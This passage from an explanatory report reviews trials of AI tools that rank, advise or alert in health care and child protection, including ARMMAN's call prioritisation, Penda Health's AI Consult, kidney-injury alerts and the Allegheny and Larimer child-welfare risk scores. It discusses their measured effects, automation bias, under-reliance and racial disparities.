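4. It sorts the women by index, and health workers call as many from the top as they have time for.

If only the following week mattered, the index would be how much a call changes the woman's chance of listening. Suppose Asha and Bina have both stopped listening. Asha has a 5% chance of starting again without a call and a 10% chance with one, while Bina's chances are 20% and 50%. Asha is at higher risk, but her index would be 0.05 and Bina's 0.30, so Bina would get the call. The real index also counts later weeks, which tends to favour women who would keep listening once they started.

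Mate and colleagues tested the system on 23,003 women over seven weeks in 2021, randomly assigning them to three groups. In one group, ARMMAN initiated no calls. In each of the other two, staff called an average of 225 women a week, choosing them by the index in one group and by order of enrolment in the other.

| | Drops in engagement prevented, compared with no calls | Reduction | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
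| Calls by index | 622 | 32% | 0.044 |
| Calls by order of enrolment | 101 | 5% | 0.74 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the calls had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. By that standard, calls helped when the index chose the women, but showed no sign of helping when staff called women in order of enrolment. The direct comparison between the two methods did not meet the standard (p = 0.098). In the first week, all the calls by index went to women who had stopped listening, compared with 64% of the calls by enrolment. By week seven, 31% of those women were listening again in the index group, compared with 14% in the enrolment group.

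*Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), a review by the team behind the system, describes a later trial with 9,000 women that compared two ways of training the model. The team trained one version to predict listening as accurately as possible, and the system then used its predictions to rank the women. They trained the other on how much listening the resulting ranking would produce, which they estimated from past records. Compared with no calls, the first version reduced drops in engagement by 10% and the second by 31%. Neither trial included a group in which staff called the women at highest risk of dropping out, so there is no direct measurement of how much better it is to rank by effect than by risk.

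Listening to messages also doesn't necessarily make mothers healthier. As of July 2024, nobody had shown a link between these calls and what mothers did, according to *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (2024). A larger study has since looked for one. ARMMAN's own ethics board approved it and participants gave verbal consent, according to *Beyond Listenership* (2025). The researchers randomly divided 34,453 women into a group with calls and a group without, then interviewed women who had received a call and similar women in the other group whom the system would have chosen for one.

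The interviewers did not know who had received a call. Mothers who had were more likely to report taking calcium after the birth, with an average score of 0.31 out of 1 against 0.24 (p = 0.041), and to know their baby's birth weight (0.84 against 0.77, p = 0.008). Verma and colleagues also call the difference for iron tablets significant (0.28 against 0.23), but its p-value was 0.098. The evidence is encouraging but limited. The women reported their own behaviour by phone, and only about half of those the interviewers tried to reach completed the interview. The survey also covered other health topics, so one or two differences could have appeared by chance. The answers do not show whether fewer mothers or babies fell ill.

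The system went into regular use in April 2022, and Verma and colleagues say more than 350,000 mothers have benefited. Each week it sends its list directly to an app on the health workers' phones. By the default test, it has an intervening role in allocation, because health workers call the women on its list unless someone steps in. But the result is only a conversation with a health worker. A woman who isn't on the list still gets the messages and can request a call by ringing the service and hanging up.

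Ranking by effect can put the people who are hardest to help last every week. A woman who shares her husband's phone may need the information badly and still be unlikely to respond to a call. ARMMAN does not record caste or religion, so *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) tested for unfairness by education and income instead. Those tests might not reveal whether women of a particular caste rarely get a call.

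### A phone call or a knock at the door

The same score can lead to very different actions. REACH VET, a programme of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, estimates patients' risk of suicide so that clinicians can review the care of those at highest risk and contact them. Facebook's suicide prediction tool, one of the eight cases that Wang and colleagues examined, informed decisions about whether to refer someone for a welfare check, which in the United States is often carried out by police.

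Suicide attempts are rare, so most flags are false, as with the sepsis alert. Suppose 200 of 100,000 patients will attempt suicide within a year, and a model has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 99%. It flags 100 of the 200, along with 998 other people. If a flag leads to a friendly call from a clinician, the 998 lose a few minutes, and some may be glad of the attention. If it leads to a visit from the police, officers enter the homes of 998 people who were not about to harm themselves, and the visit might frighten some of the other 100 away from seeking help. Improving the risk score cannot show whether it does, because the score predicts suicide attempts and does not measure the effect of a visit.

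### Outbreak warnings and border tests

An outbreak warning system estimates risk for a place instead of a person. It might combine case reports and sewage samples to warn officials that infections in a district are likely to rise, but officials decide whether to close schools. This advisory role is sensible because a forecast of hospital admissions does not estimate how many of them a school closure would prevent. If officials act and the wave never comes, the forecast may look wrong because the action it prompted prevented the wave.

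There is little research on whether such information leads to better measures. *Impact, use, and implications of artificial intelligence in public health decision making* (Campbell, Goodtree and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of AI that informed decisions by health officials and elected leaders. Of 13,239 records from 2014 to 2024, seven met its criteria. All seven concerned COVID-19, with uses such as supporting vaccination decisions, tracing contacts and enforcing quarantine. Most only described or explored a use, with little measurement of outcomes. The review concentrated on decisions by elected officials and its search ended in 2024, so it would have missed forecasting studies that did not discuss officials' decisions, as well as newer systems.

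Deciding whom to test for an infection is closer to the umbrella problem. A swab doesn't change whether a traveller is infected, so prediction alone can help a country a lot when it is short of tests. In 2020 Greece used a system called Eva to choose which arriving travellers to test for COVID-19. Some tests still have to go to travellers from countries with lower infection rates, because otherwise border staff would be slow to notice a rise there. And a positive result protects other people only if the traveller isolates.

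### Letting a system allocate

Automatic allocation is easiest to defend when the action is mild, someone has tested its effect, and there is not enough of it for everyone. If ARMMAN's system picks the wrong woman, a health worker spends a few minutes on an unnecessary call. Trials suggest that the calls do some good for the women it picks. Because staff can't call everyone, some women will miss out under any method, including calling them in order of enrolment, which did no measurable good. If ARMMAN had enough staff to call every woman who stopped listening, it would have little reason to rank them.

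Joint replacement fails the first of these conditions because denying someone the operation is not a mild action. Operations may be scarce and the prediction of death may be good, but a patient who loses her place because of a score goes on living with the pain, so the score is better used to inform her and her surgeon. A police visit to someone with a high suicide score is not mild either, and its effect is also uncertain. In both cases a more accurate model would make fewer mistakes, but the action would be just as harsh for the people it still misjudged.

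## Trials of AI advice to clinicians and patients

In more than a hundred experiments, people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but not better than the better of the person or the AI alone. This supports only part of a common argument for having AI advise clinicians, which is that each can correct for the other's mistakes, so together they do better than either would alone. A surgeon who sees a patient's predicted risk of death, for example, can weigh it against information the model lacks, such as how much the patient wants to walk to the shops again.

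### People with AI, people alone and AI alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did a task alone, how well an AI system did it alone, and how well people did it with the system's help. The paper puts different tasks on one scale using Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

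People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). One set of experiments in the review shows how both can be true. It used the same screen layout and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

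Across the experiments, where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. People who can identify most birds, for example, would keep the AI's correct answers and overrule many of its mistakes, while people who are little better than chance at spotting fake reviews wouldn't know which answers to overrule.

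If hospitals resemble these experiments, giving a doctor the final say improves accuracy most when the software is worse than she is, and reduces accuracy when the software is better. Many organisations can't let software decide, for legal or ethical reasons, so the relevant comparison for them is between a doctor with AI advice and a doctor alone. In the experiments, people usually did better with advice than without it, but showing them an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference. That is discouraging for rules like the FDA's, which rely on a professional reviewing the basis of a recommendation, although many of the participants were not professionals. Results also varied greatly between experiments, and most researchers used their own test platforms instead of real workplaces.

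The review's search ended before most research on language models was published. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning in one randomised study of written cases, though the model did well alone. A later randomised trial on decisions about patient care found a modest improvement. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that, in a prospective test, a model's suggestions improved the accuracy of less experienced doctors but not that of specialists.

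These results mostly fit the earlier pattern, because the advice helped the people who knew least and users did not gain the model's full skill. The larger change is that researchers have begun to test language-model advice on real patients. But evaluations are still typically retrospective, as Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) note in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*.

### Following wrong advice

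Electrocardiograph machines, which record the heart's electrical activity, often print a suggested diagnosis next to the trace. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of traces that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and in 10% they gave unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding.

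Automation bias can affect even careful clinicians, because accepting a suggestion takes less effort than checking it, which requires reading the trace as if the AI hadn't labelled it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify, so automation bias may be worst in the cases where clinicians most want help.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured the effect directly. Twenty-seven radiologists used the standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product that the researchers had in fact simulated. They made the first 10 suggestions correct to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

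| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists misread most of the mammograms. The experiment doesn't show how often this would happen in a clinic, because few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time, and no patient's treatment depended on the radiologists' ratings.

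Wrong advice from language models may be more persuasive because their prose is fluent and confident. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. In the blood disease study, biased output from the model removed much of the benefit to doctors, and asking the model for further analysis did not restore it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice helped greatly, but wrong advice left them less accurate than with no advice.

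### Alerts that doctors stop reading

Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake and disregard even important alerts because there are so many, which is called alert fatigue. Epic's sepsis alert could easily cause this, since it gave about 24 false alerts for each true one near Boston. A nurse who has responded to 24 false alerts has good reason to finish what she is doing before responding to the next. But the studies of that alert measured how well it predicted sepsis, so they can't show whether it helped or harmed patients.

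Researchers have run trials on patients of a simpler alert, for acute kidney injury, which is an abrupt drop in the kidneys' ability to filter blood. The condition has no symptoms, so doctors often miss it, but a blood test for creatinine, a waste product, reveals it. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested a pop-up that appeared when a doctor opened the chart of a patient whose creatinine had risen by a set amount. The pop-up linked to a list of suggested tests. It used a fixed rule instead of machine learning, and only 11 of the 6,030 patients in the trial turned out not to have the condition, because of laboratory errors.

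The software randomly assigned patients at six American hospitals to have the alert or not. With the alert, doctors ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients instead of 34.8%, and recorded the diagnosis for 70% instead of 63%. These changes made no measurable difference to patients overall. Within 14 days, 21.3% of those with an alert had worsened, needed dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% of those without.

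At the two non-teaching hospitals, however, 15.6% of patients with an alert died, compared with 8.6% of those without. If the alert caused the difference, it led to about seven extra deaths for every 100 patients who had one.

There are reasons to take this seriously. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap (p = 0.003), and the death rate at these hospitals had also been 8.6% two years before the trial. But these hospitals had only 765 of the patients, and Wilson and colleagues grouped hospitals by whether they taught only after seeing the results. They also could not find a cause. Extra fluids, changes in medication and the number of other alerts doctors received did not explain the deaths. They suggest that alerts might distract doctors from more important work, or push them to act for fear of a lawsuit. They treat the finding as a hypothesis for further research.

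The trial had enrolled patients without asking for their consent, partly because an alert seemed unlikely to affect anyone's welfare. But an alert can do harm even when it is correct, because it takes up a doctor's attention and changes what she does next. People often overlook this risk in advisory systems in general because a doctor still makes every decision.

Two years later, Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023), in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, tested a more specific alert. It appeared for patients with kidney injury who were taking drugs that might make it worse, so the clear response was to stop the drug. According to The Hospitalist, the trial had more than 5,000 participants, and the alert led doctors to stop significantly more of these drugs. Outcomes improved in one subgroup. That benefit needs the same caution as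 the deaths at the non-teaching hospitals, because a trial with many subgroups can show benefit or harm in one of them by chance.

*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Patients with alerts were no less likely to die than those without. Their kidney injury progressed less often, but they received more dialysis.

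Results depend heavily on the type of study. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* counts 10 non-randomised studies of kidney alerts, seven of which reported better patient outcomes, while three randomised trials suggested less benefit and possible harm. One reason is that the patients treated before and after a hospital installs an alert can differ in other ways. *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle* reports that deaths fell at a South American hospital after it introduced an alert and a set of standard treatment steps. But more patients in the later group stayed at the mildest stage of the condition, which may account for some of the improvement. A hospital that judges its alert by comparing this year's deaths with last year's could easily keep an alert that has no effect.

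### A second opinion in Nairobi

The most thorough tests of language-model advice in ordinary care come from Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most of the patients. As an officer types her notes, a tool called AI Consult sends them to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It does this each time she finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the medications, and returns one of three colours:

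- **Green** means no concerns.
- **Yellow** means moderate concerns, which she can open or ignore.
- **Red** means a serious safety concern. She has to acknowledge the pop-up before she continues, but can then leave her decision unchanged.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits at 15 of the clinics, where Penda had randomly given half the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool. OpenAI funded the study, and some of its staff helped to analyse the results. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. The panel found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group that had it. The published figures imply that about 49% of visits in that group had a treatment error, compared with 57% in the other group.

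The panel that rated the care saw only the clinicians' notes, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer ones, so some of the improvement may be in their record-keeping rather than their care. The raters agreed with each other only a little more than chance would predict. When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not significant (p = 0.23), and only about 40% of patients answered.

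How patients feel may also be a poor guide to the quality of care. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek help elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had come for a prescription and received it.

A second trial measured effects on patients' health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 2.2% of 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of 4,654 in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08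 includes no effect. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

The trial rules out a large benefit but not a small one. Treatment rarely failed in either group, and detecting a modest change in deaths or hospital admissions would probably have taken more than 100,000 patients. Reviewers rated the notes of officers with AI Consult higher for diagnosis and treatment planning. The model cost about four cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

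An average can also hide individual cases. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a Penda clinician, says AI Consult helped her catch a child's condition that she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started the child on medication, and the child may need surgery. If Njeri had sent the child home, the missed diagnosis might well not have counted as a treatment failure within 14 days.

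### Ignoring right advice

AI Consult might have helped more if clinicians had followed it more often. Experts who reviewed 1,000 red alerts for Agweyu and colleagues rated 92% of them as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts judged the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. They considered only 42 of the alerts unsafe or inappropriate, so most of the unjustified responses were probably under-reliance (ignoring a system's output when it is right).

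The earlier study includes a possible case of under-reliance in which an infant died. The infant came to a clinic with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and AI Consult produced several red alerts that recommended checking the child's breathing again and giving oxygen. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician had seen the alerts, because the software did not yet display them reliably or record who had acknowledged them. A hospital that wants to reduce under-reliance has to know whether clinicians saw the alerts, since retraining staff won't help if the software fails to display them.

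Penda reduced the share of red alerts left unresolved for a while. In the first month of the earlier study, clinicians with AI Consult left red alerts unresolved about as often as the comparison group, whose alerts were recorded but hidden from them. Treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which was not significant. Penda then fixed delays in the software, appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, and told clinicians how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the other group, and the reduction in treatment errors grew to 12.7%.

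The second trial added no incentives to use the software, which may partly explain its weaker results, although it also measured a different outcome. An organisation that buys the software without the coaching would probably get results closer to the second trial's. Coaching also carries a risk, because a clinician whose manager scores her on unresolved alerts may start accepting wrong ones.

### When patients ask for themselves

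When a language model advises patients directly, no clinician is there to ignore or correct its advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested three models from 2024 with 1,298 British adults. Each participant read an invented case, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, then named conditions that might explain it and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of the models or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

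When given the whole case directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. Compared with people without a model, they were no better at choosing an action and significantly worse at naming a condition.

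Comparing what the models said with what people wrote down shows where the information disappeared:

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full case | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, at some point in its conversation with a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Person's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

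The first loss happened because people did not tell the model enough. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the person's first message left out relevant information. In seven of those, the person added symptoms later. A doctor would have asked about the missing symptoms, because patients often don't know which ones matter.

The second loss happened between the model's reply and the person's answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. People listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they picked from the model's suggestions hardly better than chance. Small differences in wording could also change the model's advice. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages, and the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down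 in a dark room.

The researchers also replaced the human participants with patients simulated by a language model. These named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, so a developer who tested only on simulated patients would have missed much of the problem. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* found that six models diagnosed less accurately when the simulated patient reasoned in a biased way. This suggests another way information can get lost, but the study involved no real patients.

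Newer models would probably score higher on the full cases, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether that would help real users or widen the gap. A better model can't use a symptom nobody has mentioned, though it might find one by asking more questions. The study also used invented cases. People with real headaches may describe them more fully, or may be too frightened to do so.

### What distinguishes advice that helped

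The studies differ in how much they can show about patients.

| Study | Randomised? | Measured patients' outcomes? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney alert, Wilson and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No overall difference, more deaths at two hospitals |
| Kidney alert about specific drugs, Wilson and colleagues | Yes | Yes | More of the drugs stopped, better outcomes in one subgroup |
| First AI Consult study, Korom and colleagues | Yes | By phone, for about 40% of patients | Fewer errors in the notes, no significant difference for patients |
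| Second AI Consult trial, Agweyu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Better notes, no significant difference for patients |
| Chatbots for the public, Bean and colleagues | Yes | No, invented cases | No better than usual methods, worse at naming conditions |

None of these trials changed one feature of the advice while holding the rest constant, so comparing them gives only tentative lessons. The clearest is that advice needs to come with a useful action. Both kidney alerts identified the same condition, but one concerned particular drugs that doctors could stop, while the general alert left them to decide what to do about a condition with no proven treatment.

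An alert must have few false alarms to help, but that is not enough, since the general kidney alert had almost none and still did not help. Frequent alerts were already a problem in Penda's early tests, when AI Consult showed red whenever a note lacked patient history that the clinics did not normally record. Penda relaxed the threshold in response. One clinician complained that AI Consult still showed red when she prescribed an injection, even after she had noted that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. If that happens every week, she may dismiss a correct red alert about an injection.

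The timing of advice can affect whether a clinician is willing to change her mind. Penda first considered having the AI check the notes when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take it back, so Penda moved the check to when the clinician finished each section of the notes.

This timing also means that the clinician has already written a diagnosis when AI Consult responds, whereas the radiologists in the mammogram experiment saw a suggestion as they read. Judging first should protect her against automation bias, but it may also make her more likely to rely too little on the AI, because she has a decision to defend. The results from Kenya are consistent with this, since there were many signs that clinicians ignored good advice and few that they caused harm by following bad advice.

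Whether clinicians should make their own judgement before seeing the tool's advice depends partly on whether they are better than the tool. Clinicians who are better should judge first and use the tool as a check. When the tool is better, this order may waste much of its advice, so the clinic needs some way to make clinicians reconsider, such as asking for a reason when they leave a red alert unresolved. A member of the public with a sudden headache is in a harder position, because she may be unable to make a medical judgement first or to tell which of the model's suggestions is right.

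## Advice to child protection workers

When a teacher or neighbour reports a family to a child protection hotline, a worker has to decide whether to send an investigator. She has only the caller's account and the agency's records to go on, whereas a clinician can usually examine her patient. A needless visit would frighten the family, but a child may stay in danger if no one goes.

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has given workers a risk score for these decisions since August 2016. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, a web page from the county's Department of Human Services, describes the score as still in use. The tool is probably the most closely studied advisory system in social services.

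### From a phone call to a decision

Allegheny County DHS (2024) describes a process that handles more than 80 decisions a day:

1. Someone reports a concern. State law requires the county to investigate alleged physical or sexual abuse. The county can choose whether to investigate other concerns, such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. These make up about four-fifths of reports, and the tool affects only these decisions.
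2. A call screener checks the details and adds anyone else who lives in the household.
3. The software looks these people up in linked public records, which cover past child protection reports, welfare benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health.
4. A statistical model converts hundreds of items from the records into a score from 1 to 20, where 20 is the highest risk.
5. The screener and her supervisor decide whether to investigate. If they do, the investigator never sees the score.

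The software sets a default decision for the highest and lowest scores. If a family scores 18 or more and has a child under 16, the screen shows the label "high-risk protocol" in place of the number, and the software selects an investigation. If a family scores 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the software selects no investigation. A supervisor who disagrees with either default has to change it. For all other families, the tool only advises.

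Supervisors often accept the tool's default. Between December 2016 and November 2018, staff did so in 61% of the reports it had flagged for investigation, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). A wrong low-risk default is harder to discover than a wrong high-risk one, because nobody visits the child.

### What the score predicts

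The score estimates how likely a judge is to order a child's removal from home within two years. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again. The county dropped that prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

Removal has a similar weakness, because it records what officials did. It misses children whose injuries nobody noticed and includes children whom a court removed needlessly. A high score can also help cause the removal it predicts, because it can prompt an investigation, and a court is unlikely to remove a child without one. The county's web page now describes the score as the likelihood of "harm within two years", a stronger claim than the county's 2024 account supports.

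Some evidence suggests that the score tracks harm. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023), a commentary that defends the tool, cites 2020 research that compared scores with medical records. The 5% of children scored as highest risk had almost three times the injury rate of the 50% scored as lowest risk. The rate of suicide and self-harm was 1.0 per thousand in the highest-risk group and 0.1 per thousand in the lowest.

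The county also argues that its workers needed help. Before they had the tool, they investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. But the model assigned those risk levels, so these figures measure how often workers' decisions differed from its scores, and the workers may have been right in some of those cases.

### When the screen showed the wrong score

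Radiologists in the mammogram experiment often followed wrong suggestions, and hotline workers might do the same. A software fault in Allegheny County let researchers test this. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the screen sometimes showed a score that was too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the correct ones for 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017, all of which workers had been free to investigate or dismiss.

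Workers caught many of the scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Their suspicions seem to have been well founded. Among the families they investigated in that range, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15% of the others.

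Workers were less successful when the score was too high. At the time, they needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a family that the tool had marked for mandatory investigation. They investigated 66% of families with this mark, and 57% of those who had it by mistake. Many of the wrongly marked families may have had correct scores just below the threshold, though, since most of the errors were small.

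De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons why workers did not simply follow the score. They could still open the original records, which showed the history the faulty queries had missed, and they had learned to read those records before the tool existed. New workers who have always had a score might not do as well. The fault was also an accident rather than a planned experiment, so families with wrong scores may have differed from the rest in other ways.

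### What screeners add, and what they don't know

A screener can interpret a family's history in ways that a model built on administrative records can't. For example, a model may treat five earlier reports as a sign of danger, while a screener who reads them sees that the same former partner made all five during a custody dispute.

Anna Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed Allegheny County's screeners for a 2022 study. According to the county's Department of Human Services, which has an interest in the tool's reputation, the researchers found that screeners used details of the allegation to work out what was causing a family's problems, and used that explanation to decide whether to trust the tool's score.

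But the screeners did not know what data went into the score or how it was weighted. Some reran the tool with slightly different information to see what changed, and one asked a researcher to explain it. Some also felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing. The county has since said it will train new staff in how the model works and give screeners feedback on their overrides.

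### A randomised trial in Colorado

None of this shows whether a score makes children safer. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested this with a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado. That tool also uses a scale of 1 to 20 to predict whether a child will be removed from home within two years, based on family history but not the new allegation. Teams of about five workers meet each weekday morning to discuss new reports, and the county investigates about 30% of them.

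Between November 2020 and March 2022, the software showed the score for a randomly chosen group of families and hid it for the rest. Each family stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. Workers did not have to look at the score, and no score triggered a default. Workers wrote the score in their notes at least 73% of the time when it was available.

The trial covered 4,681 children. Grimon and Mills linked them to statewide hospital records and built a harm index from six kinds of visit that can indicate abuse or neglect.

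| Hospital visits | Change when workers had the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Harm index (all six combined) | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| High-priority admissions | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injuries | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | −12% | 0.335 |
| Substance use or exposure | −44% | 0.063 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | −16% | 0.585 |
| Assault or self-harm | −34% | 0.142 |

The standard deviation measures how much children's results vary. Children who went into foster care during the trial had a harm index 0.46 standard deviations higher than those who did not, so an average improvement of 0.05 standard deviations is meaningful.

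All six kinds of visit fell, but none of the changes is statistically significant by itself, and the combined result only just is. In January 2025 Grimon and Mills reported a 29% fall for injuries, which they have since revised to 21%. Total hospital visits did not fall significantly, which makes it less likely that the results are due to parents avoiding hospitals after contact with the agency.

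### How a score can help workers who don't follow it

Workers with the score did not investigate more families overall, or more families with high scores, but children could still benefit. Suppose two families both score 17. Without the tool, the team spends much of its discussion piecing together each family's past. With it, one number summarises that past, and the team can pay more attention to the new report. The team may then notice that a violent boyfriend has just moved in with the first family, while the report about the second repeats an old complaint. If the team investigates the first family instead of the second, it visits a child in danger without investigating more high-scoring families.

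Several results fit this explanation. Among children whom teams decided not to investigate, the harm index was later 0.06 standard deviations lower in the group randomly chosen to have their scores shown to the team. The agency had investigated neither group, so teams that saw the score were probably better at picking out the children who were safe. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6% when it hadn't.

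When the teams had the score, they also mentioned siblings or custody more often in their notes, and used more words such as "new" and "prior" that place an event in time. Almost all the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those where the teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

Workers may also have considered how much good an investigation would do, and not just how much risk the child faced. Within the previous year, the county had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score, and another visit might have added little. The same distinction between risk and effect matters when choosing whom to invite to an exercise class. Grimon and Mills can't rule out the simpler explanation that seeing any number on the screen would have reminded workers to consider the family's history.

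They also estimated what would have happened if the county had automatically investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favoured the algorithm, this did no better than workers who had the score. The paper's abstract concludes that people and the algorithm together "would outperform" automation, but the difference in harm to children was not statistically significant under realistic assumptions.

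Investigating the highest-scoring cases by default, as in Allegheny, might also have added little in Larimer. Among children who scored 20 and got no investigation, the later harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool and about 0.1 above with it, so there were fewer endangered children left for a default to help.

### Would other counties see the same benefit?

Larimer is richer than the American average, and its workers decide in teams, which may have helped them use the score well. In another randomised trial in Colorado, Maria Fitzpatrick and colleagues found that a similar tool reduced the time spent on each report by about 5%, but the trial was too small to measure effects on children.

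*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) found that showing teams the score had only modest effects in a larger county in the western United States. The study used about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023. Because of a technical limit, morning teams could see the score and afternoon teams could not. The paper reports that morning teams investigated fewer low-risk families and more often chose a less intrusive kind of investigation, but these effects faded over time.

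The evidence for even these effects is weak. The method requires comparing morning and afternoon teams before and after the tool arrived, but the earlier records do not show which session handled each report. The paper also says in one place that the tool *increased* investigations of low-risk families. Vaithianathan led the team that developed the Allegheny tool, so she has an interest in the results.

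### Racial disparity in scores and in decisions

In a 2022 paper, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared what workers in Allegheny County had decided with the tool to what would have happened if the county had investigated every child the tool rated high risk. The county then sent them corrected data, and they repeated the analysis. The table uses the new figures, from Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

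| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The score alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Using the score alone would have more than doubled the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children. It would also have meant investigating more children of both races, so the comparison is not quite fair. But there is also a gap at the stricter threshold for mandatory investigation, which 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children reached.

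The new data reversed another result. In the original analysis, the score alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than workers with the tool. In the new analysis, it was 2 points less accurate, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is better.

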